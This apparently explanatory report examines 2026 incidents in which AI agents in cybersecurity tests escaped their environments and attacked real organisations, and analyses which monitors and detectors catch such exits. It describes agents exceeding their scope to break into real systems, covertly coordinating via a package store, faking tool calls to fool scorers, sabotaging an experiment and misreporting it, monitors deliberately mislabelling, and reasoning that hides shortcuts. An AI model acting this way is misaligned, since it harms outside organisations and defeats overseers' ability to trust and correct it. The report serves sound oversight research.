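The entries for the models are based on their written reasoning, which may not reflect what they had worked out. In July, Anthropic wrote that the models believed their targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

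Two of the models produced signals that could have alerted staff. The early version of Opus 4.6 first tried to abort before it had accessed anyone else's machine, so an automatic alert for a failed abort could have reached someone in time. The research model recognised the name of the company it had broken into and decided to stop, but this stayed in the transcript until Anthropic went looking. The company was no safer as a result, because its staff still didn't know they had to change their passwords. An agent that detects that it has left its test environment needs a way to report this as well as a way to stop.

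### How Anthropic found the incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. The announcement prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, and it stopped all of them the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs in which a model could have had internet access. It notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

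By then, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in. These organisations had the most to lose, but nobody had told them that a test was running. The models also mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords, which can look like the ordinary attacks that websites constantly receive.

The search took about a day, but the connection had been open since at least January. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connection before testing, monitored the runs live, or reviewed the transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. Any of these steps might have revealed the problem months earlier.

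The July review also missed the January incident because nobody had opened that run. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic, the search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

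These runs are hard to find because they are so rare. The seven known runs make up about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts that Claude reviewed, so even a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 9,200 false alarms.

The search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small sample. A search with a 50% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about once in 16 tries. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, so unfamiliar kinds of incidents may be harder to find. The first stage could miss exits that involved no internet access, such as an agent reading internal files without permission.

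So far Anthropic has searched its own records with its own model, so METR's involvement could help. By September, Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. This should let METR check whether Anthropic searched the right records.

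### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI understood

The OpenAI case is harder to date because OpenAI's staff noticed parts of it several times before they understood it.

The agents were supposed to work in isolation, with no direct internet access. They could download software packages from an internal store, and some began using it to leave each other messages and to reach the internet. OpenAI says an internal team saw an agent doing both in late May. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

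On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the store knocked it offline. Responders investigated the next day and found that its security had been breached at administrator level. They took it down, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the public internet on 8 July.

By this point, staff had received alerts, traced them to the right test and found the message board. But they treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' communication was. The Waymo car in San Antonio failed in a similar way when it detected the water but kept going.

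The agents then broke into Hugging Face, which noticed before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an anomaly detector that uses a language model to separate serious security signals from everyday noise. The company hasn't given an exact detection time, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts the agents' last action at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after the security team had cut off access, so staff must have known by then. According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first obtained confidential information from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face therefore took at most about 58 hours to notice, over a weekend.

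Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose they were. It reported the intrusion to the police and published its disclosure on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring detected strange activity in the company's own systems. The activity came from agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure and was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but the alert finally led OpenAI to discover the connection. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its investigation. The companies recognised that it was the same incident only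 when they compared their evidence, 23 days after the on-call staff had decided to let the test continue.

### What METR and Redwood found

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

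Most of the agents had an impossible task. They were trying to trick the test's automated scorer into passing them, and they hoped Hugging Face held clues about how it worked. The agents realised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined anyway because they thought it would help the group and were inclined to help other agents. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in.

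The behaviour of OpenAI's agents is the clearest evidence from 2026 that detecting an exit from the test environment and responding to it are separate abilities. Many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules, so better awareness of their situation would probably not have stopped them. Opus 4.7, by contrast, had assumed that its real target was part of the exercise.

Wijk and colleagues also found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, where the transcript showed one command but the agent had run another. The fakes they found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. Subtler fakes could have escaped notice. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, though the two findings may concern different logs. Even so, an agent's transcript can't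 be assumed to be independent evidence of what the agent did.

Wijk and colleagues had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The reading agents made errors that the investigators took some time to catch, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so it does not explain why the warnings in May and June led to so little.

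### The UK test with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project, using fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code.

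In this case, the agents had internet access by design because they needed to download tools, so a check for internet access would have found nothing wrong. The agents left their domain through their actions online, and AISI had no monitor that assessed those actions as they happened.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the software project. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, soon found the malicious code, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. This was the quickest response of the three testing organisations, but the detection was partly lucky, because the alert might not have come that morning if the agent had used an ordinary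 connection.

People outside AISI also noticed. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. AISI doesn't state whether the maintainer refused before or after the alert, so either may have been the first to detect a problem. The maintainer could judge the proposed code without knowing that an AI agent was behind it or what the agent's instructions were.

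AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier. It is now checking its past tests for similar behaviour and plans an independent review with METR.

### A false tip to the police

In one exit that involved no hacking, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders on 18 July. Anthropic disclosed this on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

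The tip was marked as spam. Like PyPI's removal of the malicious package, this limited the harm but apparently didn't alert Anthropic. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

The disclosure is consistent with Anthropic's report that its September search found no other cases as severe as the four break-ins. It also shows that the results of such a search depend heavily on how severe a case must be to count. A false murder tip is minor compared with a stolen database, but it becomes more serious if a detective spends a week investigating it.

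### How long it took

| Case | Exit began | First known to notice something wrong | Testers recognised what had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | January | Anthropic's staff | August, about seven months later |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and the research model | April or later | PyPI, for Mythos 5's package; Anthropic's staff for the others | 24 July, up to almost four months later |
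| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | 8 July, when agents regained internet access | Hugging Face, by 13 July | 20 July, 12 days later |
| AISI's test | 25 July | AISI's security monitoring or the project's maintainer | 28 July, three days later |
| False police tip | 18 July | Not clear | About two months later, including the time taken to report it |

In the table, the delay in the OpenAI case starts on 8 July. It would be almost eight weeks if it started with the disallowed internet access in late May.

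In the two cases that testers recognised within days, the agents had triggered general security monitoring for intruders and unusual traffic. That monitoring did not depend on what the agents' task was or whether they thought they were in a simulation. But it could detect only exits that produced unusual traffic on a network somebody was watching. Anthropic's incidents occurred in an outside company's environment that neither company was watching live, and they went unnoticed until somebody read the transcripts.

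In the UK case, a single alert was enough to halt testing. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June but let their test continue. Timing may explain part of the difference, because by 28 July OpenAI's disclosure had shown what such an alert could mean.

### The exits nobody has found

It is hard to judge detectors from the publicly known cases alone, because somebody eventually noticed every one of them. Suppose agents leave their domain 100 times. In 20 cases they are noisy, generating a lot of strange traffic, and in 80 they do their damage quietly. A security monitor that catches 80% of the noisy exits and 5% of the quiet ones would find 16 noisy and 4 quiet exits. Anyone studying only those 20 cases would conclude that most exits are noisy and that security monitoring finds them, even though most were quiet and the monitor missed 80 of the 100.

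Some successes also go unreported. There is no break-in to report if a model reaches a real website, recognises it and stops at once, or if a network block keeps the agent from getting out. Only one of the four Anthropic incidents ended because the model recognised a real target, but the four can't be used to estimate how often models catch themselves, because Anthropic was looking for runs in which a model had already done harm. An estimate would also have to count the runs in which a model found the open connection and left it alone.

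The cases show that particular failures can happen, but not how common they are, particularly in ordinary use, where models normally have safeguards that were switched off for these security tests. One run is enough to show that a model can recognise a real company and keep attacking it, or that an abort command can fail when it is needed. The cases also show that a company can be wrong for months about whether its test environment is sealed.

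Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and found the January incident because it was preparing records for METR. Without those two events, all four incidents might still be unknown. Anthropic has encouraged other AI companies to review their own tests. A company that has not reviewed its tests may have no known incidents for that reason alone.

Companies could measure how often a search misses exits by planting staged ones among their real transcripts and counting how many it finds, much as Anthropic's trial tested human reviewers with planted dangerous commands. If a search found 95 out of 100, its true miss rate for similar exits would probably be between about 2% and 11%. Some staged exits would have to be in neglected sets of transcripts, because the January run went unnoticed in one. Others should include written reasoning in which the agent insists that its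 environment is simulated, because the reviewer is likely to be a language model too and might accept that claim.

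## Which detectors still work when the model misreports?

A language model that reviews an agent's transcript may accept the agent's claim that its environment is simulated. Anthropic found an example in September 2026, when it replayed transcripts from Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and the research model to see which of its monitors would have caught the models' attacks on real organisations. An offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's written reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

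### With and without the reasoning

The monitor was a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions, followed by a second-stage filter. Anthropic had designed it mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also relied on it to catch unusually reckless actions like these. It was far better at spotting the attack when it saw the user's messages, the tool calls and their results but not the reasoning. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the internet it was using was simulated, and when the monitor could read this, it judged the model's actions on that basis.

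Even 1% of Mythos 5's roughly 1,900 actions is about 19 flags, and anyone who followed up on one could have discovered the attack. Anthropic still concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident, perhaps because a few scattered flags look like the false alarms that a second stage is meant to remove.

The monitor would have flagged the research model's attack, but probably only because the model eventually noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. The monitor flagged none of the tool calls or results. Anthropic suggests that the harm was hard to recognise from the rest of the transcript, since breaking into a machine during a hacking exercise looks much the same whether the machine belongs to the exercise or to a stranger. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring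 can fail in this situation, when the reasoning is the main clue.

A company could run the monitor twice, once with the agent's reasoning and once without, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. That would have caught all three attacks, because the monitor flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack even with the reasoning included. If a run looks much more dangerous without the reasoning than with it, someone should also check the reasoning.

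But two versions would raise more false alarms than one, and Anthropic gave no false alarm rate for either. A monitor that flagged half the actions in every hacking exercise would have done just as well on Mythos 5's transcript.

### Classifiers that read only actions

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode never receives the agent's explanations, so Mythos 5's claims about a simulation could not have influenced it. The table compares the classifier's results with those of the other monitors.

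| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | About 1% of actions | About 50% of actions | Flagged, thanks to the model's own admission |
| Offline monitor, without reasoning | About 50% of actions | No figure published | Probably missed |
| Auto-mode classifier | 66% of actions | 55% of actions | 7% of actions |
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns | Over 40% of turns |
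| New blocking monitors | Caught, no rate published | Caught, no rate published | Caught, no rate published |

Auto mode lets an agent continue after a block, so its effect depends on what the agent does next. In a limited number of replays, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company and went back to reconnaissance. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Anthropic saw only simple workarounds and believes auto mode would have stopped both attacks.

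The research model rarely resumed its attack after a block, but few of its actions would have been blocked. If blocks fell at random on 7% of its actions, the first would come at about the 14th action on average, by which time the model might already have broken in. Anthropic thinks the block rate was low because the run looked unusually like a normal exercise, and auto mode's instructions allow intended exercise activity. Ignoring the agent's explanations protects the classifier from a false account, but it doesn't establish who owns the target.

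The cyber classifiers that stop people from using Anthropic's released models for hacking would have blocked all three runs almost immediately. They reacted to the instructions, which described an offensive security exercise, and flagged many actions the models took before reaching the internet. Because hacking was the assigned task, they would have ended a properly contained exercise too. Anthropic leaves them off in such tests because they flag so much. They could be a good detector of domain exit for an ordinary coding agent, which has no reason to hack anything.

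The new blocking monitors look for actions that leave the intended domain, such as an attempt to escape the test environment or unexpected internet access. They block the action before it runs, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic reports that they catch these behaviours reliably, but it built them after the incidents. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen.

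### What the models said when questioned

Anthropic also tested what a supervisor could have learned by asking the model. Researchers cut the transcripts off at various points, inserted a question from a human and collected the replies.

In 89% of its answers, Opus 4.7 described the company it was attacking as real, and in 75% it described its access to the company's system as authorised. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty. When the researchers asked what the system was, it assigned average probabilities of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to a real company with no connection to the exercise. That 25% would have been enough to stop an agent using the 0.9 threshold from the invoice example.

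The researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. Opus 4.7 admitted every time that it did not have permission. In one exchange, it first said it was 95% likely to be authorised, then said it should have stopped as soon as it realised the system was real.

This doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 knew all along. The second question strongly hints at its answer, and language models often back down when challenged. A useful control would be to ask the same question of a model that did have permission. If that model also backed down, the concession would be of little use for detecting an authority exit. Opus 4.7 hardly ever considered the matter unprompted. When Anthropic replayed key moments, only 1.5% of runs included reasoning in which the model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission.

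Whether Mythos 5 acknowledged that it might be affecting real systems depended on when it was asked. Shortly after it decided to upload a malicious package, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged this possibility. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. A supervisor who waited until publication, the most dangerous step, to ask would have received reassurance instead of the warning that an earlier question would probably have produced.

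Confronting the model didn't help much either. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5 gave better answers than the original. Researchers showed the copies each tool result from the run separately, without the history, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly stated this in its reasoning for only 1% of actions. In a similar comparison for the research model, covering the period when it was debating whether the internet was real, the figures were 66% for the copies and 31% for the original.

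This suggests an easy-to-build detector, in which a fresh copy of the agent's model classifies each result as real or simulated without seeing the agent's interpretation. Before relying on it, engineers would need to know how often the copies label simulated results as real, because a copy that labeled everything real would have scored 100% on Mythos 5's results from the real internet.

### A real target and a forbidden one

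In another experiment, Anthropic changed the evidence in Opus 4.7's transcript and measured how often the model still acted against the real company.

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass logins | Any action on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| Record showing a business registered years ago | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system forbidding access | 21% | 2% | 23% |
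| Operator's note forbidding access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, while more proof that the company was real made almost none because the model already accepted that it was.

An agent can often tell whether a system is real by examining it. Permission, however, depends on what people have decided, and the system may contain no trace of their decision. Suppose the invoice agent correctly works out that it is connected to the real accounts and not the practice copy. It now knows that it has left its test conditions, but to know that making a payment would exceed its authority, it must also know that only the clerk may release money. Opus 4.7 guessed whether it had permission. It assumed that the company was in scope because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company's name matched its target's.

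Mythos 5's behaviour was harder to change. Just before the model committed to uploading the malicious package, the researchers added stronger signs that the internet was real. Its reasoning then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45%. Only a flat statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package.

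The research model did stop when it firmly believed its target was real. In the original run, it recognised that the target was a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the company was real, it stopped every time. So a detector that prompts an agent to recognise its situation could work well on one model and poorly on another.

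Reminders of the limits also wore off quickly. A message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the decision, in 55% when one turn of the model's own activity came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. An instruction at the start of a long task may be hundreds of turns old when it matters. Software could repeat it before every risky action, but reminders, unlike a network block, may become less effective with repetition.

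These experiments replayed a few moments from a few runs. The models had often done something harmful before those moments, which may have made them more likely to continue. In longer replays, another Claude model had to invent the tool results. The differences between conditions are therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

### Anthropic's first explanation

In its July report, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It relied on the models' reasoning, in which they regularly called the internet a simulation. If the models had simply been mistaken, an accurate prompt and a sealed network would have fixed most of the problem.

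In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. After the replays and a closer reading of the transcripts, it concluded that the models' reasoning had leaned towards the simulation despite considerable evidence against it. Its investigators, much like the offline monitor, had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Anthropic acknowledged this and said it was partly because it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

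The correction does not establish what the models believed. Researchers examined 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had referred to its environment as simulated, using a tool that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. In 44 of them, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can produce fabricated output, and Anthropic calls this evidence weak. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

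Researchers have the most experience interpreting written reasoning and answers to questions, so Anthropic still trusts these more than replays or readings of activations. This may be reasonable for an investigation that has weeks to compare several kinds of evidence, but a live monitor has to decide about one action within seconds. It can check the address the agent is connecting to, which doesn't depend on what the agent believes.

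### Biased reasoning or deception?

The evidence from these incidents points mainly to biased reasoning. Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real system when it saw them in isolation, but it explained them away during the task. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the attacks and no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

Two findings fit this picture less well. Mythos 5 contradicted itself under questioning, so at least one of its answers did not honestly report its beliefs. It also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise.

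Newer models appear to have less of this bias. Anthropic scored it from 1 to 10 in simulated scenarios designed to provoke it. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 averaged below 2. In a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution was out of scope, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This was true, so the test doesn't measure how often they would mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

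Training may explain part of the difference. Anthropic left certain tasks out of the training for Mythos 5's final version, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It now considers the omission a mistake.

Simulations provide clearer evidence of deliberate deception. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, had 12 models play an AI company's research agent, which had objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, Kimi K2.6 took one covert action in 20 runs, and the other ten models took none. In one run, Gemini reported that the experiment had succeeded, then admitted the sabotage when the project leader asked whether the experiment had used the approved files. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce such behaviour, so these rates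 are weak evidence about ordinary use.

The leader's question worked because it was specific, but it still relied on an accurate answer from Gemini. A program that compared the files in use with the approved ones would have found the problem even if that answer had been false.

### When the monitor misreports

Language models used as monitors can also give false reports. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label each one "compliant" or "non-compliant". The correct label was always "non-compliant".

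Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 86% of the time when told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to discourage such behaviour in future models, and 17% of the time when told that "compliant" transcripts would be used this way. In some cases, the model identified the correct label in its reasoning before giving the wrong one.

A stricter definition of "compliant" reduced Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 7%, but about three quarters of its responses then had no valid label, mostly because it refused to give one. A refusal is much safer than a wrong label because engineers can see it and send the case to a person. Models from other companies made far fewer errors, though the transcripts involved issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

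Telling a monitor in its instructions that its alarms will lead to retraining could influence its verdicts. Leaving this out helps but may not be enough, since Mythos Preview still gave the wrong label 28% of the time when no consequence was stated.

### Training that hides the evidence

Written reasoning can reveal an intention before the model acts on it, which logs cannot do. It may also make oversight easier to scale. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, argues that checking agents by hand is unlikely to keep up as their actions become more complex, and presents written reasoning as a promising thing to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in such monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warns that it might be fragile.

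Google has measured one way a detector can fail. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run penalised shortcuts, which are ways to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, but the penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

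During the run, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement while the problem got worse. If shortcuts increased at the same rate as the signs of them in the solutions, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention grew from about 11 to 46.

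Anthropic tries not to train on a model's reasoning, because doing so could teach the model to hide it. But the company found that software errors had caused it to train on reasoning in some runs.

A company could teach a model to hide its reasons without ever grading its reasoning, if results from simple environments carry over to realistic training. In *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models only for what they wrote in their final output. When the penalty was for mentioning a form of cheating, the models also stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

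OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. Better base models can solve more problems without writing out the steps, and some kinds of training can give models more control over what they write. The study measured these two abilities, which are imperfect indicators of how well monitoring works.

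A company may not notice when a model gains control over its written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, but nobody knew that at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

### What each detector relies on

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Does the model write it? | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own warning or confidence | Its interpretation of the situation | Yes | Exits it misreads, explains away or hides |
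| Questions from a supervisor | The model's answers | Yes | Exits it denies, especially late in a task |
| Monitor that reads the reasoning | Reasoning, actions and results | Partly | Exits the reasoning justifies or leaves out |
| Fresh copy of the model | Individual tool results | Mostly not | Patterns across several steps, and errors the copies share |
| Probe of the model's activations | Numbers computed inside the model | No, but the model produces them | Unfamiliar tasks, and signals that researchers misinterpret |
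| Action classifier | The user's request and proposed actions | Only the actions | Ordinary-looking actions on the wrong target |
| Fixed limit | Position, network address or permission | No | Anything its rule doesn't cover |
| Security monitoring | Network traffic and server logs | No, but its actions affect them | Quiet exits, and networks nobody is watching |
| Person approving actions | Usually a proposed command | Often | Hidden effects, and rare dangers among routine requests |
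| Person checking results | A payment, a code change or a damaged system | The result may be its work | Harm that happens before the check |

A classifier or auditor that judges an agent's actions needs a record from the machine that executed them, because the agent's transcript can show a different command from the one it ran. Some transcripts from OpenAI's agents did this. Even an accurate record doesn't show whether the invoice agent calculated the backdated discount correctly.

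### When one misreport gets past two detectors

Developers use several detectors to try to make up for the weaknesses of each. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards for robots to stacked slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but together they help prevent accidents. This works best when the holes are in different places.

Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of exits. If their errors are independent, they both miss

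0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04,

or 4% of exits. Now suppose that in one case in ten, the agent gives a false account that persuades both detectors. In the other nine, they each miss 20% independently, as before. Together they miss

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.136,

or about 14%, more than three times as many.

Part of this increase comes from each detector now missing 28% of exits. But even if each still missed only 20% in total, including the cases in which the false account persuaded it, about 11% of exits would get past both. Testing the detectors one at a time would not reveal this overlap.

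Adding a third detector that relies on the same false account, and is otherwise as good as the first two, only reduces the combined miss rate from about 14% to 11%. Adding more such detectors can't bring the rate below 10%. If the third detector instead doesn't use the account and independently misses half of all exits, the combined rate would fall from 14% to about 7%. For a company whose monitors all read the agent's reasoning, a simple check of network logs could therefore help more than another advanced language model.

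The one-in-ten figure is invented. Anthropic's replays show that a false account can mislead a monitor, but they don't measure how often the same account would mislead two monitors.

### Experiments that would help

Engineers could test which detectors still work when the model misreports by staging the same exit several times in a sealed environment and changing only the agent's account of it. One transcript would contain accurate reasoning, another would explain the evidence away, and a third would have no reasoning. Every detector would review all three, along with harmless runs with the same kinds of reasoning. If a detector missed many more exits when the reasoning explained them away, it would be depending on the agent's account.

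The engineers should also count the exits that pairs of detectors miss together. In 200 staged exits, two independent detectors with the miss rates above would jointly miss about 8, while the pair that sometimes accepted the same false account would jointly miss about 27, a difference large enough to see clearly.

A separate experiment could test whether detectors recognise limits on authority. Some targets would be real and others simulated, and the agent would have permission to attack only half of each group. The real targets would be live machines belonging to the testers, so that nobody else could be harmed. To pass, a detector would have to flag attacks on the forbidden targets in both groups and ignore attacks on the permitted ones. If it flagged attacks on all the real targets, it would be checking only whether a target was real.
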